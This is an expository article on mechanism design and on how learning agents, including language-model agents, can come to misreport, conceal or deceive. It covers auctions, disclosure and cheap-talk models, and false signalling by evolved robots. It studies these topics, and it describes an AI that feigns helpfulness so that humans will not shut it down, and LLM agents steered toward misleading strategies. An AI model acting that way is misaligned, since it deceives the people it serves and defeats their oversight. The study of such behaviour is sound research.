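# When incentives reward false reports: deception by learning agents in designed mechanisms

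## Mechanisms, truthful reports and learning agents

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report into an outcome. An auction turns bids into a winner and a price, a school-choice scheme turns ranked lists into places, and a training reward turns a model's answers into a score. The rules depend on information that only the participants have, and a participant may do better by reporting it falsely. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules remove the incentive to misreport. Its classical results concern participants who reason perfectly. Many participants are now learning programs, and it is less clear how well these results apply to them.

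The field began with the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), he described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a pre-specified rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In 1972 he added the participants' motives. A participant's private information, such as how much it values an item, is its *type*, and the message it sends is its *report*. In a *direct* mechanism, the report names a type.

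Agents don't have to report their true types. Suppose a village splits the cost of a drainage ditch in proportion to what each farmer says the ditch is worth to him. A farmer who expects the others to pay for the ditch gains by understating its value to him, and if enough farmers do the same, the ditch doesn't get dug.

### When the truth is the best report

Write g for the rule, t for a participant's true type, t′ for any other type, r for the reports of everyone else, and u(x, t) for what an outcome x (payments included) is worth to a participant of type t. A direct mechanism is *strategyproof* if

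u(g(t, r), t) ≥ u(g(t′, r), t) for every t, t′ and r.

Truthful reporting is then a best response whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if truthful reporting is a best response when the others also report truthfully. This condition is weaker because the inequality has to hold only on average over the others' possible types. Hurwicz, however, used "incentive-compatible" for the stronger property, which *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) also calls "truthful" and "strategy-proof". The *misreport gain* is what the best false report earns minus what the truthful one earns. It is never positive in a strategyproof mechanism.

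The standard example is the second-price auction, also called the Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a bidder values the item at v and the highest bid among the others is p, any bid above p wins and earns v − p, and any bid below p loses and earns nothing. The bidder's own bid has no effect on p.

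- If v is greater than p, winning is profitable. A bid of v wins. So does every other bid above p, at the same price, while a bid below p throws the profit away.
- If v is less than p, winning costs more than the item is worth. A bid of v loses and earns nothing, as does every other bid below p, while a bid above p wins at a loss.
- If v equals p, winning and losing both earn nothing, and the bid makes no difference.

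A bid of exactly p produces a tie, which is settled at random. The expected payoff is then an average of the payoffs from winning and losing, which cannot exceed the better of the two. So no bid does better than v. This proof requires no assumption about how the other bidders chose their bids. Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) gives much the same proof.

Some numbers bring out a feature that matters later. A bidder with a value of 10 who faces a best rival bid of 6 earns 4 by bidding 10, and also by bidding 7 or 50. The truth is a best report here, but many false reports tie with it, and a program that learns only from payoffs gets no signal that separates them. (If the winner pays its own bid instead, as in a first-price auction, a truthful bid earns nothing even when it wins.)

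Vickrey's auction works because a participant's report affects what it gets but not the price it faces. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended this idea to public projects in the early 1970s. In their scheme, the village digs the ditch only if the reported values add up to more than the cost, and each farmer pays the cost minus what everyone else reported. With a cost of 100 and values of 40, 40 and 30, the fees are 30, 30 and 20. No farmer can lower his fee by understating his value, but the fees fall 20 short of the cost. Strategyproofness is harder to achieve where money can't compensate people in this way. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that in quite general environments the only strategyproof mechanism is a dictatorship, in which one preselected participant always gets its favourite outcome. Designers therefore often settle for the weaker property, or for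 neither.

### The revelation principle

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest. By the revelation principle, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also arise from an incentive-compatible direct mechanism. A designer looking for the best rules therefore only has to search among those under which truthful reporting is an equilibrium. Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and Roger Myerson later developed the most general one.

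The revelation principle follows from a short argument. In an equilibrium of any mechanism, a participant of type t sends some message m(t). A new mechanism can instead collect reported types, compute m(t) from each one, and feed it into the old mechanism. Falsely reporting t′ in the new mechanism then has the same effect as sending m(t′) in the old one. If the false report benefited the participant, sending m(t′) would have done so too, and m(t) would not have been an equilibrium message. Reporting truthfully is therefore a best response when the others do the same, and the outcome is the same as before. For instance, if every bidder's equilibrium bid in an auction is half its value, the new mechanism collects the bidders' values and halves them to compute the bids.

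This construction moves the strategic reasoning from the participants into the rules. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, lists four things this requires that a designer rarely has: the equilibrium itself, knowledge of the payoffs and the distribution of types, a trusted party to run the rules, and a channel with enough capacity to carry a full type.

*Finding and playing the equilibrium.* Computing an equilibrium is in general PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for PPAD-complete problems. Even if a designer has found a good equilibrium, participants may not play it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the same mechanism may have other, worse equilibria, and the revelation principle does not guarantee that participants will avoid them.

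*Known payoffs.* Halving reported values is correct only if the bidder wants profit and has particular beliefs about its rivals. If an agent maximises something else, such as the number of auctions it wins, the designer's proof of truthfulness does not apply to it.

The proof that truthful bidding is optimal in a second-price auction assumes that the auctioneer follows the rules. An auctioneer who sees bids of 10 and 6 can insert a fake bid of 9.90 and collect 9.90 instead of 6, and the winner cannot tell. The price then depends on the winner's own bid, so a bidder who suspects the auctioneer of inserting bids can no longer rely on the proof. *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules* (2022) notes that this is easy online, where an auctioneer can bid under a false identity. The economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer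 cannot profit by breaking the rules in ways that bidders cannot detect. They proved that no sealed-bid auction of a single item is at once revenue-optimal, strategyproof and credible, a result that *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) summarises.

### Three kinds of learner

In online advertising, a *user* usually enters a value on a website, and software called a *bidding agent* then bids on the user's behalf in a long series of auctions. The agent is not given the equilibrium at the start, so it tries bids, observes payoffs and adjusts.

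**No-regret algorithms** are the best understood of these learners. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, define an agent's regret after T rounds as

R(T) = (total payoff of the best single bid, used in every round) − (total payoff the agent actually earned),

where both totals take the other bidders' actual bids as given. An algorithm is no-regret if R(T)/T tends to zero as T grows. The best-known example is multiplicative weights, which Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, set out in terms of costs. In terms of payoffs between −1 and 1, it runs as follows.

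1. Give each of the n possible bids a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw a bid at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Observe what every bid would have earned in that round, including the bids not drawn.
4. Update each weight: w(b) becomes w(b) × (1 + η·u(b)), where u(b) is what bid b would have earned and η is a learning rate of at most ½.

A common variant, Hedge, multiplies by e raised to the power η·u(b) instead. The theorem of Arora and colleagues implies that expected regret is at most ηT + (ln n)/η, whatever the other bidders do. Setting η to √(ln n / T) makes this 2√(T ln n), which grows more slowly than T. With 101 possible bids, the bound is about 0.043 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.0043 over a million. Multiplicative weights is also *mean-based*, which means that in each round it has almost no chance of drawing a bid whose total payoff so far is well below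 another's. Several results on auctions require this property.

A no-regret learner is further from the ideal participant than the name suggests. Its benchmark is a single bid held fixed throughout, and having no regret against that benchmark does not amount to playing an equilibrium. Joint play by no-regret learners approaches only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no participant would gain by switching to one fixed action. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with two bidders who both value an item at 1, in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. The two move together through bids of 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73, spending a quarter of the time at each, with ties settled at random. Each bidder earns about 0.271 a round and has no regret, because no fixed bid would have earned more. The average price is about 0.46, compared with close to 1 in the ordinary equilibrium.

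In second-price auctions, too, the losing bidder's agent may never settle on the truthful bid. However, *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that mean-based learners do reach it when values are drawn from a distribution and the learners start with an exploration phase.

**Reinforcement learners** adjust their behaviour to a reward signal and usually see the payoff only of what they actually did. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in situation s′, it replaces Q(s, a) with

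(1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′, ·)),

where α is a learning rate, γ is the weight on future reward, and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. Two departures from the ideal participant follow from the formula. Estimates for untried actions go stale, so an agent can stay with a poor report because it has not lately tested a better one. And since future reward counts, an agent can learn to give up payoff now for a better situation later, which an analysis of a single auction leaves out. Aggarwal and colleagues name the one-action-at-a-time update as a main reason why Q-learners behaved differently from no-regret learners in earlier auction experiments, some of which ended in collusion. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, by raising the probability of outputs that scored well.

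Language-model agents can adapt through training, which changes the model's weights, or through changes to their written instructions, which leave the weights fixed. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, built agents of the second kind to compete for contracts from a simulated client. Each agent acts under a written policy π(k). After a bidding session, it has a record τ(k) of its own statements, its rival's statements and the rewards. It reflects on this record in light of a steering goal g, which can be neutral or can favour honest or misleading strategies. The reflection yields a lesson z(k) = reflect(τ(k), g), which the agent uses to rewrite its own system instructions, giving π(k+1) = update(π(k), z(k)). In the experiments, the agents went through this loop once.

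No theorem bounds the regret of such an agent. Its first report depends on earlier training instead of equal weights on every option, so it may tell the truth when lying would be profitable or lie when lying earns nothing. After losing a contract, it learns by interpreting the loss in words, and it may be wrong about why it lost. It also reports in sentences instead of numbers, which gives it more ways to mislead.

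### Misreport, concealment, error and deception

False reports have several causes, which call for different remedies. A *misreport* is any report that differs from the participant's type or knowledge. If a bidder with a value of 10 reports 6, that is a misreport whether the cause is calculation, a bug or incomplete learning. *Concealment* is withholding relevant information without stating anything false, as when a contractor describes its past projects accurately but omits that it cannot meet the deadline. An *error* is a false report that the participant believes to be true.

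*Deception* is narrower. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) start from a philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. To apply this to software, they need tests for belief and intention that rely only on behaviour. They represent a situation as a structural causal game, a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs whose arrows show what influences what and what each agent can observe. One can then change part of the diagram and work out how the agents would have acted. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement to be true and would have acted differently had it known the statement to be false. It intends an effect if it would have chosen differently had the effect been guaranteed whatever it chose.

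Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target then decides whether to attack. The signaller gains 2 if it escapes attack and 1 if its action suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 by bluffing, but would get only 1 by retreating honestly, because the target would attack.

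When the signaller is weak, this play meets the definition. The target behaves as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had known the signaller was weak, so it holds a false belief. The signaller does not share that belief. The bluff is also intentional, because a weak signaller would have retreated and earned 3 if the target had been certain not to attack.

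A tennis umpire who mistakenly calls an out ball "in" also causes a false belief and intends the player to accept the call. This is an error rather than deception because the umpire believes the call too.

Under the definition, the deceived party must also be an agent. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) adopts a definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A fixed auction rule is not an agent by that standard, so a bidder who bids low misreports their value but deceives no one if only the rule processes the bid. A seller who reads the same bid and uses it to set next month's minimum price could well be deceived.

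Definitions of deception differ on whether the sender must intend to deceive. Ward and colleagues require intention, but concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) leaves intention out. It defines a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own and responds rationally to it, and the response benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition is easier to apply to a trained model, whose intentions are hard to establish, but it covers more cases. Suppose one submarine honestly sends another the location of a minefield and noise garbles the message. Ward and colleagues do not count that as deception, because the sender never meant to create a false belief. Under the survey's definition it could count if the sender benefited from the other submarine's mistake. An experimenter who wants to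 measure a deception rate has to choose one of these definitions or count false statements without judging the motive.

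## Calculating what a false report earns

The first check on any mechanism is to calculate its misreport gain. In the earlier notation, the gain for a participant of type t who faces reports r is

G(t, r) = max over t′ of u(g(t′, r), t) − u(g(t, r), t).

Most definitions let t′ include the truth, so the gain is zero rather than negative wherever honesty is best. Papers on auction design usually call this quantity "regret". Unlike the regret of a no-regret learner, it compares two reports at a single moment, one of which is always the truth.

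Few mechanisms in use eliminate the gain from a false report. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, note that the US Treasury has used a variant of the first-price auction since 1929, and that several large advertising exchanges had recently switched to first-price rules. One reason is that first-price rules are easy to explain. Another is that the general version of Vickrey's auction requires each bidder to report a value for every possible bundle of items, or 1,023 values for ten items.

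The size of the gain from a false report is usually the useful thing to know. A mechanism is *approximately incentive compatible*, with tolerance ε, if no participant can gain more than ε by misreporting while the others report truthfully. The tolerance is in units of payoff, so an ε of 0.01 is negligible when the items are worth 100 and serious when they are worth 0.05.

### The same bidder in two auctions

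Suppose a bidder has a value of 0.8 and faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a first-price auction, a bid of b wins with probability b and then earns 0.8 − b, so its expected payoff is

(0.8 − b) × b = 0.8b − b².

The slope of this expression is 0.8 − 2b, which is zero at b = 0.4. A bid of 0.4 wins 40% of the time and earns 0.4 when it wins, or 0.16 on average. The honest bid of 0.8 wins 80% of the time but earns nothing, so the misreport gain is 0.16.

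In a second-price auction, the winner pays the rival's bid c instead of its own. Adding up 0.8 − c over all rival bids below b gives an expected payoff of 0.8b − b²/2, which peaks at b = 0.8.

| Bid | First-price payoff | Second-price payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | **0.16** | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.00 | **0.32** |
| 1.0 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

Dube gives a formula for the expected payoff in a first-price auction that holds for any distribution of rival bids. A bidder with value v who bids b expects to earn (v − b)·F(b), where F(b) is the probability that the rival bids below b, and the best bid lies below v. Current language models can find this bid. Dube told 25 commercial models to maximise a client's expected surplus in a first-price auction against a rival whose bid was uniform between 0 and 300. Seventeen of them bid half the value they were given,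 up to a ceiling of 300, at all 25 values he tried.

A small gain from lying does not mean that reports will be close to the truth. In the second-price column, bidding truthfully earns the most, but bidding 0.6 instead of 0.8 earns only 0.02 less. A participant that doesn't notice differences of 0.02 could therefore bid anything from 0.6 to 1.

### Whose reports are known

The 0.16 is an average over what the rival might bid. A bidder who somehow knew that the rival had bid 0.3 could bid just above 0.3 and earn almost 0.5, against nothing for honesty. Economists attach different names to the gain depending on what the participant knows and what the analyst averages over. Suppose both bidders in the first-price auction have values uniform between 0 and 1, and the rival bids honestly. The same auction then has at least four "gains":

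- The worst-case *ex post* gain is 1. It arises when the bidder has a value of 1, the rival bids almost nothing, and the bidder knows this.
- The *interim* gain is at most 0.25. The bidder knows its own value v but only the distribution of the rival's bids. Its best bid is v/2, which gains v²/4, and this is largest when v is 1.
- The *expected ex post* gain is about 0.167. The bidder knows the rival's bid each time, and the analyst averages over both values.
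- The average interim gain is about 0.083. The bidder knows only its own value, and the analyst averages over that as well.

A designer who quotes an ε without naming the measure could be off by a factor of twelve. The interim gain suits a one-time sealed auction. If agents can observe or predict each other's reports, as they often can in a long series of auctions, the ex post gain is safer.

All four figures also assume an honest rival. If the rival bids half its value instead, the bidder with a value of 0.8 still does best by bidding 0.4, but now wins 80% of the time and earns 0.32. The reward for misreporting has doubled because the other side misreports too. (Where a user acts through a bidding agent, only the bids that some report could steer the agent to should count, which is the idea behind within-range regret.)

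### Searching for the best false report

With many items or complicated rules, there is usually no formula for the best false report, and the designer has to search for it. Balcan and colleagues set out a procedure for the interim gain, which needs only samples of participants' types:

1. Draw N samples of the other participants' types.
2. Choose a finite set of types, such as an evenly spaced grid.
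3. For each pair of a true type and a false report from this set, compute how much the false report gains, averaged over the samples.
4. Take the largest average as the estimate.

The sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The error from the grid is harder to control because auction payoffs jump. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a first-price bidder who has a value of 1 and faces four sampled rival bids between 0.775 and 0.85. A bid just above 0.85 beats all four and earns about 0.15. But on a grid of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, every bid either loses all four times or pays the full value of the item, so the estimated gain is zero. Their guarantee for grids requires the jumps to be spread out, so that few of them fall between neighbouring grid points. They prove that this holds under mild assumptions for several common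 auctions, including first-price and generalised second-price auctions.

Grids also become unusable as the number of items grows. With 1,000 possible values for each of ten items, a bidder has 10³⁰ possible reports. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) searches the possible reports by gradient ascent instead. Its auction, RegretNet, uses one neural network to turn bids into an allocation and another to turn them into payments. Training raises revenue and penalises the expected ex post gain from false reports. If every combination of values is possible, this gain is zero for all bidders exactly when the auction is strategyproof.

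To estimate the gain, the search starts from a random false report and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff. For the final evaluation, Dütting and colleagues ran 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points and kept the best result. They found average gains below 0.001 over 10,000 test cases.

Even gains this small can affect revenue. In one setting with a single bidder and two items, RegretNet earned 0.554, while the best strategyproof auction earns 0.550. Dütting and colleagues attribute the excess to the small gain that remains. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2021) proves that, with a single buyer, tolerating a gain of up to ε adds revenue of at most order ε^(α/(2α−1)), where α depends on the curvature of the revenue function. If α is 2, the exponent is 2/3, and a tolerance of 0.001 can add revenue of the order of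 0.01. The reliability of a claim that a learned auction earns more than older ones therefore depends on how accurately the gain was estimated.

### How far the searches fall short

*Bridging the Gap between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested those estimates by searching for profitable misreports in four neural auction designs more thoroughly than the original evaluations had. One of the four, RegretFormer, from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), also relies on a gradient search.

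| Auction network | Bidders and items | Original search | You and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 and 10 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| ALGnet | 3 and 10 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| CITransNet | 3 and 10 | 0.00024 | 0.00482 |
| RegretFormer | 2 and 2 | 0.00004 | 0.01831 |
| RegretFormer | 3 and 10 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |

RegretNet's figure stayed about the same. The others rose by factors of about 3 for ALGnet, 20 for CITransNet, and 71 and 458 for two versions of RegretFormer trained with different limits on regret. In the largest case, a bidder whose value for each item is at most 1 could gain about 0.37 by lying. RegretFormer's revenue there was 6.18, against 5.54 for RegretNet, but the 6.18 assumes truthful bids, and these bidders have a good reason to lie.

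The original searches stopped too early or started from too few points. RegretFormer's evaluation used a single random starting point, while RegretNet's used 1,000. When You and colleagues ran RegretFormer's search with the smaller step size and larger number of starts from ALGnet's evaluation, the estimate rose from 0.00517 to 0.14402. Increasing ALGnet's search from 100 steps to 2,000 raised its estimate from 0.00014 to 0.00467.

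Their own method first finds the best false value for each item separately, keeping the bids on the other items honest. The work grows only in proportion to the number of items. The largest single-item gain is a lower bound on the most a bidder can gain by lying, since a bidder could always lie about that item alone. ALGnet's published search had returned 0.00156, below the bound of 0.00217, so it must have missed a better lie. The method then starts gradient ascent from these single-item lies and from all of them combined. With five bidders and ten items, it took 1.19 hours to reach an estimate that a brute-force gradient search needed 216.9 hours to match.

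The gain from a false report found by search is a lower bound on what lying can gain in the case examined. A search that finds no profitable lie proves much less, because it may have missed one. The figures from You and colleagues may likewise understate the gain. They could compare their method with exhaustive search only in auctions of two items, with one, two or five bidders, where the two agreed to within 0.00001. Nobody knows the true gain for ten items. Dube observes that testing more cases would not help, because the underestimate comes from the search within each case. He recommends scoring each case with a method that does not underestimate the gain, then adding a statistical margin for the cases left out.

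One such method encodes the network as an integer program, an optimisation problem for which a solver can prove that its answer is the best possible. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) uses it to obtain guaranteed upper bounds on the gain for a given set of valuations. This required a modified version of RegretNet, which had lower revenue and higher regret than the original. The method is also slow. In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026), verification by integer programming took 21 to 100 minutes for ten auctions.

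Even an exact average can hide a few cases in which lying earns a lot. An average gain of 0.001 over 10,000 cases could come from ten cases in which lying earns 1 and 9,990 in which it earns nothing. An agent that learns to recognise those ten has a strong incentive to lie in them. The average also measures only what one participant gains by lying alone, once, under the payoffs the designer assumed, so it sets no limit on what two colluding bidders could gain.

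### What silence earns

Concealment needs a separate calculation. Suppose a seller has evidence of its product's quality that it can withhold but cannot fake. The payoff from staying silent depends on what the buyer infers from the silence, which has to be worked out together with the seller's behaviour. In an auction, by contrast, the rules fix what each bid earns against given rival bids.

If everyone knows that the evidence exists, those who hold it tend to disclose it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed this in 1981, and economists call it *unravelling*. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those above 3.8 disclose. An employer then assumes that a silent student has the average of the rest, which is 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now do better by disclosing,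 which lowers the average for silent students to 2.45. The process continues until the employer assumes that a silent student has the worst possible grade. It can't settle earlier, because only students at or below the grade the employer assumes would stay silent, and their average would be lower than that grade. In one of the models in Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, buyers reason the same way and treat whatever a salesman withholds as unfavourable to the product.

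The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling fails when some sellers have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none, because a seller with unfavourable evidence can then pass for one with none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this as the common theme of several later models.

Let quality be uniform between 0 and 1, let evidence exist half the time, and let the buyer pay the expected quality. Sellers with evidence disclose if their quality is above some threshold T. Silence then comes from two groups. Half of all sellers have no evidence, and their average quality is 0.5. A further T/2 of all sellers are hiding a quality below T, and their average is T/2. The price after silence is therefore

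(½ × ½ + T/2 × T/2) / (½ + T/2) = (1 + T²) / (2(1 + T)).

A seller exactly at the threshold must be indifferent, so this price equals T. That gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, and T = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Sellers with evidence of a lower quality stay silent, and the buyer pays 0.414 for their products. A seller with a quality of 0.1 gains 0.314 by staying silent. About 29% of silent sellers are hiding evidence, and the buyer can't tell which ones. On average, the buyer pays what the silent sellers' products are worth. Sellers who have no evidence lose money, because they receive 0.414 for products worth 0.5 on average.

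The buyer's scepticism of silence has a limit. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) describes two opposing effects of a higher threshold. Silence is more likely to be concealment, which lowers the buyer's estimate, but the concealed types are better on average, which raises it. In the example, the price after silence is 0.5 if nobody conceals, falls to its minimum of 0.414 at the equilibrium threshold, and would return to 0.5 if everybody concealed.

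Concealment falls slowly as evidence becomes more common. If a fraction p of sellers lack evidence, the same algebra gives T = √p / (1 + √p). Sellers below 0.24 stay silent when p is 10%, and those below 0.09 still stay silent when p is 1%.

Unravelling can also fail when everyone has evidence. If disclosure costs c, the threshold in the uniform example is 2c (for c below ½), so at a cost of 0.1 everyone below 0.2 stays silent. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure remains an equilibrium unless the cost is so high that some participants would rather be taken for the worst type than pay it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that concealment may also be possible when the receiver has only finitely many actions. Suppose a client hires any contractor whose expected quality is at least 0.4. If all contractors stay silent, their expected quality is 0.5,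 so the client hires and no contractor gains by disclosing.

Smith notes that company managers volunteer bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests reputation and the threat of lawsuits as possible reasons. Neither reason applies to a software agent rewarded only for the current sale, so the models may describe such an agent better than they describe managers.

A designer can set the score for silence instead of leaving a buyer to infer what it means. If silence scores 0, nobody gains by hiding evidence, but a participant who has none scores 0 even though its expected quality is 0.5. If silence scores 0.5, that participant is scored fairly, but anyone with evidence of a quality below 0.5 has a reason to withhold it. No single score solves both problems while the designer cannot tell participants who lack evidence from those who are hiding it, so audits and penalties can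 be worth the expense.

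## Predicting whether learning agents will arrive at deception

The misreport gain measures how much an agent would benefit from a lie if everyone else's reports stayed fixed. A learning agent may never find that lie, or may find it and lose the benefit once the other side has learned too.

A lie benefits the sender only if the sender and receiver have different goals, the sender has information the receiver lacks, and the receiver acts on the message. To learn to lie, an agent must also try the lie often enough for the extra payoff to show. The lie lasts only if the receiver adapts slowly or still does better by acting on the message than by ignoring it.

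### What free talk can convey

Economists call messages *cheap talk* if they cost nothing to send, commit nobody to anything and can't be verified. The sender can therefore lie, unlike the seller in the disclosure models, who could hide evidence but not fake it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) works out how much information such messages can convey.

Suppose a department knows how much money it needs, θ, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Head office sets a budget a and wants it to match the need, so it loses (a − θ)². The department wants b more than it needs, where b is its *bias*, so it loses (a − θ − b)².

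Exact honesty can't be an equilibrium if b is above zero. If head office believed every figure, the department would report θ + b. If head office subtracted b from every figure, the department would report θ + 2b. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any equilibrium the department in effect reveals only which of a few intervals its need falls in.

In an example with a bias of 0.1, the department says "low" if its need is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and head office responds with the midpoints of those two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. A department that needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both budgets, so it has no preference between the two words. Departments that need less prefer the smaller budget and departments that need more prefer the larger one, so none of them gains by using the wrong word.

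In general, each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it. N intervals therefore fit between 0 and 1 only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

This allows seven intervals at a bias of 0.01 and two at 0.1. Once the bias reaches ¼, one interval covers the whole range, so no information passes. At any bias there is also an equilibrium in which the department says whatever it likes and head office ignores it.

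Head office isn't fooled in any of these equilibria. When it hears "high", it correctly concludes that the need is above 0.3. So when participants understand each other's incentives, a conflict of interest reduces the information they share but doesn't cause systematic error. Learning agents don't start with that understanding, and a department gains by inflating its figures for as long as head office takes them at face value.

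### Sellers who can claim anything

A simpler market shows how this plays out over time. An item is good half the time, in which case it is worth 1 to the buyer, and otherwise it is worth 0. Only the seller knows which. Sellers of good items say "good", and sellers of bad items say "good" at a rate L and admit the truth otherwise. By Bayes' rule, a buyer who hears "good" and knows L should believe it with probability

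½ / (½ + ½L) = 1/(1 + L).

The buyer's average profit per purchase is this probability minus the price.

| Rate of lying, L | Probability that "good" is true | Profit at a price of 0.6 | Profit at a price of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

At a price of 0.6, the buyer avoids a loss on average only while L is at most 2/3. Suppose the buyer starts out trusting. A seller with a bad item earns 0.6 by lying and nothing by telling the truth, so adaptive sellers lie more and more often. L rises past 2/3 because each seller still gains from its own lie whatever the average rate is. The buyer then loses money on average and has a reason to stop buying.

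How soon the buyer stops buying depends on how it learns. Suppose it compares its total profit from buying with the zero it would have earned by not buying, as a mean-based learner does. After 100 honest claims, it has a profit of 40. If every seller of a bad item then starts lying, the buyer loses 0.1 per purchase on average and needs about 400 more purchases to use up that profit. About 200 of those purchases are worthless items, which sellers sell for 120 in total. A buyer that counted only its last 50 purchases would usually stop much sooner.

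Once the buyer stops buying, lying and honesty both earn zero, so nothing pushes L back down. Sellers of good items can't sell either. Sellers learned to lie because it was profitable, but their lying destroyed the market it depended on. If the agents keep exploring, L may drift below 2/3, the buyer may try buying again, and the cycle can restart.

A small cost of lying changes this outcome. If each lie costs the seller 0.06, then in one equilibrium L is 2/3 and the buyer accepts 10% of "good" claims. A lie then earns the seller 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 on average, which equals its cost, and the buyer breaks even. Learners may circle around this point without settling on it, because more trust encourages lying, which in turn reduces trust.

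*At a price of 0.4*, the sellers learn the same lie, but the buyer still earns 0.1 per purchase even at L = 1, so it keeps buying. The sellers therefore keep lying, but a buyer who knows the rate of lying is no longer misled. It gives an item the seller calls good a 50% chance of being good, the same chance it would give without the seller's report.

Compared with a market of honest sellers, the buyer loses 0.2 per item offered at both prices. At a price of 0.4, this money goes to the sellers of bad items. At 0.6, nobody gains, and the sellers of good items lose a further 0.3 per item offered.

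Whether the outcome at 0.4 counts as deception depends on the definition. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives a test that refers only to behaviour. In a two-player game, a sender has an incentive to deceive if it influences the receiver only through what the receiver can infer about some fact, and the receiver would have acted differently had it observed the fact directly. In the paper's example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and it always helps humans so that they won't shut it down. Its helpfulness carries no information about its type, but the definition still applies because a human who could see the type would shut down an unaligned system.

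The sellers at 0.4 pass this test too, since a buyer who could see the quality would refuse the bad items. Once the buyer gives up at 0.6, no message affects what it does, so the incentive disappears. The behavioural test suits a designer worried about buyers paying for worthless goods. To find out whether buyers hold false beliefs, the designer has to compare their estimates with the true rate.

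### Robots that compete for food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated 100 colonies of ten robots over 500 generations. Each colony foraged in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. A robot gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. There was no penalty for using the light, but other robots at the food could crowd it out, because only eight of the ten could feed at once.

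The researchers formed colonies of either clones or unrelated robots, and bred the next generation from either the best individuals or the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times from random starting behaviour. In three combinations, robots with working lights collected more food than robots with disabled lights. In one of those three, clones bred by colony performance, the robots came to signal near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight.

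The exception was unrelated robots bred by individual performance, the only combination in which colony-mates were purely rivals. In all 20 runs, these robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 runs the other robots were still drawn to blue light. These colonies did worse than colonies without lights.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that this happened in stages. Early robots flashed at random, but because they gathered at the food, their light was concentrated there. Robots that approached blue light therefore ate more, and the attraction spread through the population. Flashing away from the food to lure competitors became advantageous only after that. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected of receivers that adapt slowly.

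This was active false signalling. It counts as deception under a definition that doesn't require intention, such as the one in the survey *AI Deception*. The stricter definition is hard to apply because each robot had a fixed network of 30 connections and the population adapted through breeding.

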